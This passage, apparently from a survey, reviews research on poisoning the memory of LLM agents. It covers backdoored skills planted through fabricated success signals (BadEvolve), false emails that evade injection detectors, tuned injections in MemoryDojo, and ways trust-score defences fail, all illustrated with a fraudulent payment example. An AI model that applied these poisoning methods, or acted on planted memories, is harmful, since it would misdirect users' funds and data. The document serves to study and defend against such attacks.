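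The skill contains a backdoor, a rule that applies only when a later task includes a certain trigger, so the attacker must also be able to put the trigger into that task. The attacker knows how the agent learns and has access to the practice tasks, but does not need to know which model the agent uses.

Lin and colleagues tested two attack goals, which exploit the success signal in different ways. In answer corruption, the attacker wants the agent to give wrong answers when it sees the trigger. The attacker supplies wrong reference answers, so the agent's grading counts the harmful behaviour as correct. In payload injection, the attacker wants the agent to do something extra, such as adding a malicious link to its answer. The reference answers are correct and the success is real, but the grading ignores the extra behaviour, so the agent may learn it as part of the method.

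The attack has to pass four stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The agent writes the attacker's rule into a skill | The agent learns other lessons from the tasks |
| Activation | The agent loads that skill when the trigger appears | The agent loads no skill |
| Following | The agent does what the rule requires | The agent reads the skill and answers normally |
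| Effect | The attacker gets the intended result | The agent follows the rule but still answers correctly |

The first three stages correspond to the chances that an agent writes a memory, retrieves it and acts on it. The researchers saw failures at each stage when they tried a simpler attack. BadEvolve identifies the stage where an attempt failed and revises the poisoned tasks accordingly.

The attacker added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones, so the poison made up 29% to 33% of the practice set. Fewer poisoned tasks generally made the attack weaker. The main results were:

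| Goal | Test | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Payload injection | Four learning systems on three sets of tasks, with Kimi-K2.5 | 79.6% on average, from 59.3% to 100% |
| Answer corruption | One learning system on questions about tables, with Kimi-K2.5 | 80.0% |
| Answer corruption | The same system and questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.1% |

The answer corruption figures are the share of questions that the agent answered correctly without the trigger but wrongly with it. Two simpler attacks averaged 37.6% and 27.8% on payload injection. The attack also worked when the attacker prepared it with a different model from the victim's, with an average success rate of 84.6% across 12 combinations.

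The attack assumes control over about a third of what an agent practises on, which is a large share. This could be realistic for an agent that learns from tasks the public submits, but it is less realistic for a firm's purchasing assistant that practises on the firm's own invoices. Lin and colleagues leave defences to future work.

### Three ways to check whether a procedure worked

#### Independent tools

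A check is independent if the attacker cannot influence its result. The purchasing assistant needs more than the bank's confirmation. A statement from Halden showing which invoices remain unpaid would reveal the problem, as long as the firm gets it through a contact it already trusts.

Automatic grading can still depend on information from an attacker. In the BadEvolve tests with table questions, a program compared each answer with the reference answer without error, but this offered no protection when the attacker had supplied the reference answer.

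A model that only reads the agent's memory isn't independent in this sense either, because it judges the same forged text. When Pan and colleagues added a model as a judge, the success rate of forged evidence on DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 66.2% to 65.3%. A-MemGuard reduced it to 63.9%, and Task Shield, the best of the five defences, reduced it to 60.7%.

Checks against information outside the text have worked better. Noor and Jiang's judge compared reports of harm with what the agent had done, and Kwon's agents consulted an accurate staff directory. Neither study tested fabricated successes, so the evidence for independent tools comes from similar problems.

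Srivastava and He propose that an agent cryptographically sign each record once the environment confirms that the task succeeded, and ignore unsigned records. They did not test this defense, but it should exclude the records in their attack as long as the attacker's code could not use the signing key. However, if the bank's confirmation counted as success, the record of the payment to account 73 would still get a valid signature.

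#### Delayed credit

An agent can also wait before it counts a task as a success. Suppose the assistant has made three payments to account 73 when Halden complains that none has arrived. If the software had counted each payment as a success when it was made, and then counted the complaint as one failure, the routine's score would be 0.58. If it had waited for the complaint, it would have recorded no false successes, and counting all three payments as failures would give a score of 0.5 × 0.7³, or 0.17.

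Instead of waiting, the software could treat each early success as provisional and recalculate the score after the complaint. The final score would be the same, but the assistant would keep using the bad routine in the meantime. Both methods require a log of which routine the assistant used for each payment. Even with a log, it may be unclear what caused the complaint, since the same payment could have involved a routine for matching invoices, a note about the account and a rule about approvals.

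None of these experiments tested delayed credit. The closest evidence comes from *Weighted Memory Tree*, which can later change how it treats a memory. When Dao and colleagues turned off the component that condenses finished work and sets aside outdated branches, the share of compromised steps rose from 41.9% to 60.1%. This result supports later correction but is little help in deciding how long an agent should wait. Waiting also makes an agent slower to learn good routines, and some failures never lead to a complaint.

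#### Retesting

Retesting means running a stored procedure again on tasks with known answers, much as Noor and Jiang's automatic gate did with new security rules. The gate narrowed most of the overly broad rules it found, but a retest can only reveal problems that its tasks trigger.

BadEvolve's results illustrate this limit. After payload injection, the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks was on average only 1.1 percentage points lower than after clean practice, so a retest on such tasks would have shown almost no change. Even with the trigger present, accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, because the agents still gave correct answers alongside the unwanted behaviour. A useful retest would need to include the trigger and examine everything the agent did.

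The same limit applies to procedures that skip a safety check. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains a fraudulent account number. The assistant's bad routine would pass a retest on 50 randomly chosen invoices with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. A single test invoice with a deliberately altered account number would expose the routine, but the developer has to think of that test, which is easier for a known kind of fraud than for an unknown trigger.

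### Tasks whose success nobody can check

Some tasks never produce a reliable result. If the assistant writes to Halden to ask for a discount and gets 2%, nobody will learn whether a different letter would have got 5%. A system that must record an outcome may record a success because the assistant finished the letter. *Weighted Memory Tree* gives 0.75 to a search of encyclopedia pages on similar grounds, although the search produced no defensible ranking.

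It is safer to leave the score unchanged when the result is unknown. Under the invented rule, the letter-writing routine would then stay at 0.5 however often the assistant used it. But a rival routine with three fabricated successes would score 0.829 and always rank first. The memory therefore needs to store the number of verified results separately from the score. A routine with 12 uses and no verified results should not rank below one with three unverified claims of success.

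A program may still be able to check part of such a task. It can't tell whether a summary of Halden's contract is good, but it can compare the summary's dates and sums with the contract's. This would catch a routine that changes the figures, but not one that leaves out an inconvenient clause. If a mistake would be expensive, a person can approve each use of the routine, so that the decision doesn't rest on a false record of success alone.

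How a record is marked as unverified may also matter, since some models in Kwon's tests heeded doubt within a claim but ignored a warning beside it. This suggests putting "nobody has checked whether this worked" in the description of the routine itself. But Kwon tested facts about access rights and budgets, and such a sentence may have less effect on a model copying the steps of an example.

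## What the attacks achieve under realistic conditions

Many of the highest success rates come from tests that favour the attacker. In these tests, the agent's memory is small or empty, the later request closely matches the planted record, or the researchers write the record into memory themselves. By contrast, after a year of work the purchasing assistant would have hundreds of genuine notes about Halden Paper in memory, spend most of its time on other suppliers and be able to consult the firm's ledger. An attacker could reach its memory only through emails and other material it reads.

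### Competition from genuine records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack that makes a hospital agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. They used one pair of patients, one final question and 50 wordings of the attack. The attacker sent two queries before the final question, and the agent retrieved up to three past records as examples.

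They ran the attack first on an empty memory and then on one holding six genuine records, two of which concerned the targeted patient:

| Model | Memory at the start | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six genuine records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Six genuine records | 99.95% | 0% |

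The genuine records seem to have protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they displaced false records from the search results. With Llama, the injection rate hardly changed, but the model followed the genuine examples when it answered.

Doubling the planted records from two to four had no significant effect on either model. The agent ranked its memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The final question named only the targeted patient, while the planted records also named the second patient, so genuine records about the targeted patient were closer matches. Extra copies don't help an attacker if they all rank too low to be retrieved. A system that ranks memories by how often something is mentioned, as Graphiti optionally does, might respond differently.

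Retrieving more records helped the attacker. With four planted records, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three records, 20% when it retrieved five and 38% when it retrieved ten. For Llama, the rates were 0%, 13% and 27%. However, the memory held only six genuine records and the four planted ones, so retrieving ten could return all of them. Retrieving ten would help the attacker much less in a memory of thousands of records.

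The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Some percentages, such as 99.95%, cannot come from 50 attempts, and the paper uses "injection" sometimes for storing a false record and sometimes for retrieving it. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. That is plausible for attacks that swap one patient for another, but they tested only six records. Harmless queries also barely weakened MINJA's original attack on a shopping agent.

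### Why a stored attack often has no later effect

*MemoryDojo* covers longer histories and more varied work. It has 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with each task in a separate session. The attacker acts only once, usually in the first session, by adding text to the result of a tool call. The goal might be to make the agent send $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

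The benchmark compares Graphiti and Mem0 with three other memory systems. A-MEM writes a note on each session and links related notes. Letta keeps a small core memory that is always in context, alongside a searchable archive. Memora stores facts with links to the full episodes they came from, so a harmless fact can bring a poisoned episode into context.

The results use these abbreviations:

| Abbreviation | Name | What it measures |
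|---|---|---|
| ISR | Insertion success rate | Share of runs in which memory holds at least part of the attacker's text after the session |
| ASR | Attack success rate | Share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants in the session where it first reads the text |
| RSR | Retrieval success rate | Share of later tasks for which the agent retrieves some of the attacker's content |
| BRT | Task-level behavioural reach | Share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wants |
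| BR | Behavioural reach | Share of runs in which this happens in at least one later task |

With GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, all tasks in one domain and attack text that nobody had tuned, the percentages were:

| System | ISR | ASR | RSR | BRT | BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 25.3 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 23.1 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 24.2 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
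| Mem0 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 23.1 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

Insertion is common partly because it doesn't require the agent to follow the attacker's text. After each session, the benchmark passes the whole session record to the memory system, including tool results that the agent read and ignored. Agents followed the attacker's text in only about a quarter of first sessions, yet four of the five memory systems nearly always stored some of it. The benchmark also counts a stored fragment as an insertion, even if it contains too little of the instruction to cause harm.

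The stored text then has to compete for retrieval at every later task. A system's search may also omit text that the system has stored. In one banking run, Graphiti kept the attacker's text word for word in its record of the episode, but its search returned only extracted relations, which left the text out. When agents did retrieve the attacker's text, they acted on it about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0.

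An attack's success also depends on the model. GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti retrieved the attacker's content in 38.1% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.3%, even though the researchers had tuned that content to be more effective.

#### Longer histories and mixed tasks

A further test mixed tasks from all four domains and first filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations:

| System | ISR | RSR | BRT | BR |
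|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6 | 38.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 96.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 47.6 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 96.8 | 44.2 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

In every system, retrieval and later effects were lower with the conversations than in the same mixed tasks without them. The drop was largest in Letta, where retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9%. The researchers suggest that Letta's existing memories affected what entered its core memory, which is always in the agent's context.

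An attack that rarely affects a task can still affect many users. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs. The second figure is more informative for an attacker who wants one large payment from the purchasing assistant.

Tuning the attack text to each memory system can raise these rates. The researchers had a language model revise the text for each system, using trial runs in a separate simulated environment. In the single-domain tests, this raised the share of later tasks affected from 15.3% to 46.3% with Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% with Graphiti. Planting the tuned text halfway through a series, when memory already held other records, lowered the share with A-MEM from 44.0% to 31.9%.

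#### Copies that the agent makes

In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker plants text only once, so the results cannot show what an attacker gains from repetition. But an agent that acts on a poisoned memory can create a new record of that action. With A-MEM and untuned text, about 40% of the retrievals that contained the attacker's content included at least one such record. The tuned attacks produced more of these records in every system.

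The researchers suggest that several poisoned records may look like an established requirement and so reinforce one another. They didn't test this by removing the later records. The tuned text may instead have led agents to act more often, which would also create more records.

### False information in emails and invitations

The poisoned tool results in *MemoryDojo* contain instructions. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) also tested polite messages that contain false information. In one example, the agent receives an email saying that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when its user later asks it to email the colleague, it emails the attacker instead. The email about account 73 would work the same way.

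In this study's attack, GhostWriter, the attacker can send emails and calendar invitations but cannot talk to the agent or access its memory directly. Torres and colleagues adapted five memory agents to work as office assistants, ran each with four models and gave them a simulated working week of messages to remember. They tried 16 attacks five times each, resetting the memory between attacks.

The agents stored the false content in about 98% of attempts. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then retrieved it about 94% of the time on average. The activation rate, which the researchers describe as how often the memory altered the agent's behaviour after retrieval, averaged about 60% across all the agents and models.

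These rates are much higher than those in *MemoryDojo* mainly because the two studies measure success over different sets of tasks. Torres and colleagues tested each attack with a request it was meant to affect, such as asking the agent to email the colleague. *MemoryDojo* counts every later task, including many unrelated to the attack. The attack on Halden's account could therefore have a high success rate when an invoice from Halden arrives but a very low one across all the assistant's tasks.

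Of the agents tested, ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples instead of facts. But ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost never did. A memory design that resists false facts may therefore offer little protection against commands.

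The polite wording also made the attack hard to detect. When Torres and colleagues ran the injection detector PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model, it caught 85% of messages that gave direct orders but only 6% of the polite ones. Their own defence screens content before storage and again after retrieval. In its strictest form, it reduced the attack's average success rate to below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on Llama. They tested it only against attackers who did not know about it.

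Five simulated days is still a short history for an office assistant. The researchers also converted systems built for conversation or planning into email agents, so these results don't measure the attacks' success rate against any commercial product.

### When the agent can check the fact

Even when an agent retrieves a false memory, a reliable source can override it. A student project at Stanford provides limited evidence of this. The students used reinforcement learning to train a model to plant false facts, such as the wrong rent, in the memory of a simulated finance assistant. The assistant retrieved the false memory in 96.5% of 600 trials but gave the false answer in only 8.8%.

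The assistant used the false value in 6.8% of trials when it saw part of a ledger and 10.7% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test with only 18 answers in each condition, forcing it to use its tools reduced the number of false answers from five (27.8%) to one (5.6%). The assistant also had the user's profile and often a true memory to compare, so the tools don't account for all of its resistance.

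This is consistent with Kwon's staff directory experiment. The firm's ledger would protect the purchasing assistant in the same way only if the assistant had not copied Halden's account number from its own notes into the ledger.

### Measuring the harm

Success rates don't measure severity, so a poisoned memory that makes the purchasing assistant order the wrong toner counts as much as one that makes it send 40,000 to a thief. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures harm by running an agent on the same task with and without the false memory and comparing the results.

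Each task has a set of checks, and the loss $L$ is the share of checks that the agent fails. The severity of an attack, which they call counterfactual memory regret (CMR), is the average difference in loss:

$$\text{CMR} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{edited memory}} - L_{\text{clean memory}}\right]$$

To isolate the effect of memory, they remove the original false text from everywhere else the agent could read it. A positive CMR means the false memory made the agent do worse.

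In one test, the agent has to email a summary and the minutes of a meeting to a client. The checks cover the recipient, the summary and the attachment. With a clean memory, the agent passes all three, so its loss is 0. With a false address in memory, it sends the right material to the wrong person, so its loss is 1/3. The difference was the same in all 30 pairs of runs, which gives a CMR of about 0.33.

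That example also shows the weakness of equal weights. If the agent had written to the right client but left out the attachment, the loss would again be 1/3, though sending confidential minutes to a stranger is usually worse. The researchers therefore also calculate a weighted version:

$$\text{CMR}^{(w)} = \frac{\sum_q w_q\,(L_{\text{edited},q} - L_{\text{clean},q})}{\sum_q w_q}$$

Here $w_q$ is the weight of task $q$. Suppose the purchasing assistant has four tasks, including paying Halden and ordering toner, and completes all of them with a clean memory. One false memory makes it fail only the payment, and another makes it fail only the toner order. With equal weights, both attacks have a severity of 1/4. If the payment has a weight of 10 and the other tasks have a weight of 1 each, the first attack has a severity of 10/13, or about 0.77, and the second 1/13, or about 0.08.

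Zou and colleagues used a milder weighting, which doubled the weight of tasks involving money, outside tools or irreversible actions. This raised the severity of their own attack on GPT-4o from 0.568 to 0.614 on one benchmark and from 0.334 to 0.372 on the other. The doubling reflects a judgement about priorities, so these scores don't estimate financial loss.

#### More successful attacks can add little harm

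The researchers then took a fixed set of possible false memories and compared ways for an attacker to choose among them:

| How the attacker chooses | Attack success | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest success rate in earlier trials | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| Greatest loss in earlier trials | 71.3% | 0.783 |

Choosing by success rate made the attack succeed about 18 percentage points more often than choosing at random but increased harm by only 0.013. Choosing by loss increased harm by 0.100, with a slightly lower success rate. A defence that blocks the attacks that succeed most often could therefore miss the most damaging ones.

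A poisoned memory can help an agent on average. On one benchmark with GPT-4o, AgentPoison had an attack success rate of 2.5%, but the agent did slightly better overall (a CMR of −0.069). The attack success rate counts tasks that go from success to failure and ignores those that go from failure to success.

The severity figures for the researchers' own attack assume that, before planting any memories, the attacker can run up to 800 paired trials on resettable copies of the agent, with feedback on the loss in each. Someone who can only email the purchasing assistant would have to guess which false statement would do the most damage.

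### Product demonstrations and attacks in use

All of these experiments took place in laboratory settings. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether public assistants would save false memories. A demonstration like this on a commercial product shows that its real software is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that criminals have exploited the weakness.

Cisco researchers compromised the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it gave users insecure and manipulated advice. The effect carried over into every project and session and survived reboots. The researchers then worked with Anthropic's security team, and version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed the capability that the attack had used.

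The MemoryTrap attack began with a routine developer workflow, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes how one poisoned memory object could spread between sessions, users and subagents, which carry out parts of another agent's work. This shows that a single planted memory could have a wide effect in a real product, but it gives no success rate for ordinary use.

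Evidence from outside research settings is more limited. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about the rise of "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which people manipulate an assistant's memory for profit. *MemoryDojo* cites this warning as threat intelligence, along with a May 2026 report by the security firm Socket on TrapDoor, a cryptocurrency-stealing program that spread through 34 software packages. Such reports can show what attackers attempt, but not how often agents store, retrieve and act on poisoned memories, which the laboratory tests measure.

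In other incidents, agents were deceived, but it is not clear that memory was involved. Torres and colleagues mention a June 2026 case in which hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts. They use it to show that false information can mislead a deployed agent, not as an example of memory poisoning.

None of these studies identifies a field case in which the attacker relied on repetition, inflated importance, links in a graph or false reports of success. MemoryTrap used a single poisoned memory, and *MemoryDojo* cites the threat reports for the general risk that one exposure can have lasting effects. The evidence that attackers can exploit ranking signals therefore comes from experiments. Such attacks could also go unnoticed, because an operator could not tell that the software had selected a planted record for, say, its repeated mentions without a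 log of why it selected each memory.

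## Whether trust scores and source records limit these attacks

Many defences against memory poisoning give each memory a trust score, a number for how far the system should believe a record or its source. The score can depend on a record's wording, its source, its derivation (the steps by which software produced it from earlier texts) or its past usefulness. The purchasing assistant's note that Halden Paper's account ends in 73 shows how an attacker could influence each of these:

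| Basis for trust | The note about account 73 | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The email stated the number confidently | Choose the words |
| Source | The email came from an unknown address | Take over or imitate a trusted channel |
| Derivation | The assistant's summary left out the sender | Get the agent or a trusted tool to restate the claim |
| Past usefulness | Three payments to the account went through | Behave well at first, or supply false successes |

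An attacker has complete control over the wording but usually much less over the source, so the protection a trust score gives depends on how it combines the two.

### Combining wording and source

Suppose the software gives the note 0.95 for its wording and 0.3 for its source, and accepts any record that scores at least 0.5. If it averages the two scores, the note passes with 0.625, and any wording score of at least 0.7 would be enough to make up for the poor source. Using the lower of the two scores instead would give the note 0.3 and reject it, however well it was worded.

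*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested the minimum rule in Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as Halden's account number. Nous updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the estimated reliability of each new statement.

An earlier version of Nous estimated a statement's reliability from its wording alone, giving confident statements an average score of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In constructed scenarios where confident speakers were usually right, Nous always identified the current value, while a memory that kept only the latest statement identified it 67% of the time. Nous was always wrong in scenarios where the false statements were confident and the true ones hedged.

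Singh then wrote false statements in an authoritative style, and the software rated them 0.96. This shows that confident wording can raise such a score, but because Singh wrote both the statements and the scoring rules, it doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool a particular product.

In the main test of the minimum rule, four trusted statements had established the true value. An attacker then repeated a false value through a channel with a source trust of 0.2. The false value replaced the true one in these shares of 400 trials:

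| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest statement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Take the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use the minimum of wording and source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protection holds however many statements the attacker sends if the attacker's channel has a trust of at most 0.5, but it fails above about 0.55. Under the update formula, if only two values are possible, a statement with reliability $r$ multiplies the odds of its value by $r/(1-r)$. At 0.5 this factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.55 it is 1.22, and 50 repetitions multiply the odds by about 23,000.

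The formula treats a statement from a channel with a trust score below 0.5 as evidence against what it says. At a score of 0.2, each repetition divides the odds that the statement is true by four. An attacker might therefore discredit Halden's true account number by repeating it through a channel the firm distrusts. Singh did not test this attack. The software could prevent it by ignoring statements from channels that score below 0.5.

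The rule can also block true corrections. When these came from a source with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most conflicting statements. If Halden changed banks and announced it by email, an agent whose memory used this rule might keep paying the old account.

#### Claims that pass through a trusted tool

The minimum rule must account for a value's original source as well as its most recent one. Singh also sent the false value through a tool that the agent trusted but that had read the attacker's data. The attack succeeded every time when the value received the tool's trust level, and never when it kept the low trust level of its original source.

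This result shows why a system should track sources through intermediaries, but Singh simulated the tracking instead of building software to do it, and assigned each channel's trust level by hand. The tests therefore support the minimum rule when the source labels are correct, but do not show how a real system would produce correct labels.

### Why a source bonus can be too weak and too strong

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports less encouraging results for Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, Karunanidhi added three short false exchanges worded like the question. In one case, the user had 20 playlists on a music service, but the number in the false exchange was 15. The 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the memory, but they reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%.

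Aegis screens new memories for leaked secrets and signs of prompt injection, and it accepted all 360. The false exchanges contained no instructions, and Aegis could have rejected them only by checking how many playlists the user had. Its screening works much better on the attacks it was designed for. In a separate test, the full version caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in outside content and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words. The abstract reports the 83.2% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate comes from a simpler version that caught 62%.

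Aegis also takes the source into account when it searches. Leaving out some smaller terms, its score for a record is

$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{source trust}$$

Records from the user's own conversations have a source trust of 0.7, and outside content has 0. A false outside record can outrank a genuine one if its similarity is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. Aegis shipped with a similarity weight $w_s$ of 0.60 and a source trust weight $w_t$ of 0.15, which makes this margin 0.175. The false exchanges had a lead of 0.32, so the source term made almost no difference.

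Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for source trust, which raised the margin to 0.544. Three invented records show the effect when the purchasing assistant searches for Halden's account:

| Record | Source trust | Similarity | Score with shipped weights | Score with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed note that the account ends in 20 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
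| Outside email that the account ends in 73 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| The firm's own note about toner | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

The shipped weights put the email above the confirmed note. The changed weights reverse that order, but they also put the note about toner above the email. A genuine email from Halden with the same similarity would rank just as low.

The experiments found the same problem. In a second test, Karunanidhi also labelled some harmless background material as coming from outside. A third test had no false records, but labelled the evidence for the correct answers as coming from outside. The agent answered these shares of questions correctly:

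| What came from outside | No source weight | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| False records only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False records and harmless background material | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The evidence for the correct answers | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% figure overstates how well the defence works. None of the outside material in that test contained an answer, so excluding it removed distractions as well as false records. When the answers came from outside, the search retrieved none of the evidence for any question. The agent usually said that it did not know, which is safer than giving a false answer but makes the memory useless for those questions.

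With the changed weights, false records still took up 8.8% of the search results, or about 1.3 of the 15 places, in the test where they were the only records from outside. An attacker who words a false record like the expected question may therefore get it retrieved when ordinary outside information would be excluded.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many search results can come from outside content, instead of changing that content's score. For example, the assistant could reserve two of its ten results for outside emails. A genuine notice from Halden could then reach the model, but it would have to compete with the fraudulent one for those two places. Nobody has tested this limit in Aegis.

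### Why the two studies do not conflict

The minimum rule succeeded in every trial of Singh's flood test, while Karunanidhi found no useful weight for source trust. But the two studies tested different things:

| | Singh | Karunanidhi |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Probabilities for each attribute | Chat exchanges found by search |
| Attacker | Repeats a false value up to 50 times through one channel | Adds three false exchanges worded like each question |
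| Use of source trust | Caps how strongly a statement counts | Adds to a search score |
| Measure | Whether the memory's belief changes | Share of questions answered correctly |

In Aegis, high similarity can make up for a poor source, just as confident wording can when scores are averaged. The minimum rule prevents this by capping the score at its lowest component, but it would not fix Aegis's search, because true outside information would still be hard to retrieve. If the search ranked records by the minimum of similarity and source trust, an outside email with a trust of 0.3 would rank below every trusted record with a similarity above 0.3.

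Both studies found that a defence strong enough to stop false outside content also suppressed true information from the same channels. They also assumed that the system labelled every source correctly. Source trust can affect which claims a memory system retrieves or treats as true, but it does not show whether a claim is true.

### Trust earned through good behaviour

A memory can also base trust on how a source has behaved. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, presents a system that scores each agent that writes to a shared memory. The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a rate from good and bad observations:

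$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A new agent starts with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives a trust score of 0.667. If each favourable observation adds 1 to $\alpha$, ten of them raise the score to 12/13, or 0.923. Unfavourable observations increase $\beta$. By default, the system stops an agent from writing or deleting memories when its score falls below 0.3.

Bhardwaj tested an attacker that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory content. By the end of 200 operations, the attacker's trust score had fallen from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to block the attacker. Bhardwaj reports only the scores, not how many false memories the attacker wrote before the block.

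The result also depends on the weight given to each observation. If every observation had a weight of 1, 100 good ones followed by 100 bad ones would give a score of 102/203, or 0.50, and the attacker could keep writing. It would take 238 bad observations to bring the score below 0.3. The tested version must have used different weights, but the paper doesn't give them. Its description of the method gives a different formula, in which every agent starts with a trust of 1. Whatever the weights, a fraudster may need only one false record to redirect a payment.

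#### Who supplies the observations

The system raises an agent's score for consistent writing, few errors and memories that it can verify on recall. It lowers the score for contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of writing. An attacker can therefore supply much of the evidence that raises the score. A compromised agent at Halden's courier could write ten accurate delivery reports and then a false account number for a supplier. If the memory had no earlier number for that supplier, the system would find no contradiction.

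An honest agent might lose trust for reporting that Halden had changed banks, because the new account would contradict the old record. All the honest agents in Bhardwaj's tests kept high scores, but the paper doesn't describe any of them correcting an outdated fact.

The system can also score the wrong party. When the purchasing assistant turns a fraudulent email into a note, the assistant is the note's writer, so the note would benefit from the assistant's good record unless the system also scored the email's sender. Behaviour scores can limit how long a bad agent is allowed to write to memory, but they do not verify what a trusted agent writes.

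### When a trust score rejects everything or accepts poison

Sunil and colleagues combined several checks in their defence against MINJA, the attack that swaps one patient's data for another's. A language model judged whether the hospital agent's output was safe, relevant and correct. The defence also looked for phrases typical of the attack and could lower a record's trust as it aged. It stored only records with high scores.

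They ran 101 malicious queries with each of two models, using the same model as the agent and its guard:

| Model | Records considered | Accepted | Poisoned records among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 82 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 records scored 0.4 or lower and were rejected, which kept poison out of the memory by leaving it empty. Sunil and colleagues say the rejected records included harmless ones, and they identified only two as malicious queries.

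With Gemini, the defence gave all 82 accepted records a perfect score of 1.0, although about two thirds of them were poisoned, so a second check at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. Changing the threshold to anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0 would not have helped, because the rejected records all scored 0.4 or lower.

The defence combined several checks, but most of them relied on the same model's judgement of text from the attacker. It also compared answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a working hospital agent would rarely have. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking changes of patient identity against a database that the attacker cannot alter, so that the score would rest partly on evidence from outside the text.

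### Checking whether memories agree

Other defences compare memories instead of scoring each one. Singh says A-MemGuard checks for consensus across an agent's reasoning paths. That check could expose one false account number if several other records led to the correct one.

Agreement among records is weak evidence if an attacker can write many of them. In Singh's flood test, a simple majority vote resisted three false statements against four true ones but failed against ten false ones. A-MemGuard is more elaborate than a majority vote, so this result does not measure its performance. Still, any consensus check needs a way to tell whether agreeing records are independent.

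A consensus check could also remove a true record that disagrees with the rest. If Halden really changed banks, the first correct notice would conflict with months of invoices. Consensus keeps what an agent recalls consistent, which helps only when most of the available evidence is true and relevant.

### How a summary can gain authority

Defences that rely on sources fail if the record of the source disappears. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this loss from laundering, in which a memory appears to have a stronger role than its source justifies. The assistant loses the source if it stores "Halden's account ends in 73" without the sender. Storing "The user's usual procedure is to pay Halden at account 73" launders an outsider's claim into an instruction from the user.

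Agents without persistent memory can have this problem too. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced such attacks in coding agents that summarise long sessions to save space. A memory manager can reject an item, but a summariser has to process the entire session and may merge outside text with the user's requests.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, ran one test of a small model on office and banking tasks. The model presented outside content as the user's history or an accepted procedure in 99.0% of cases, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. The rate of harmful actions can therefore be low even when memory is full of records with false authority, which an agent might act on in a later task or with another model.

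#### Limiting a memory to its weakest source

Xu and colleagues propose that summarising a claim should never increase its authority, meaning the kinds of action it can justify. If $q$ is a claim and $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support it, then

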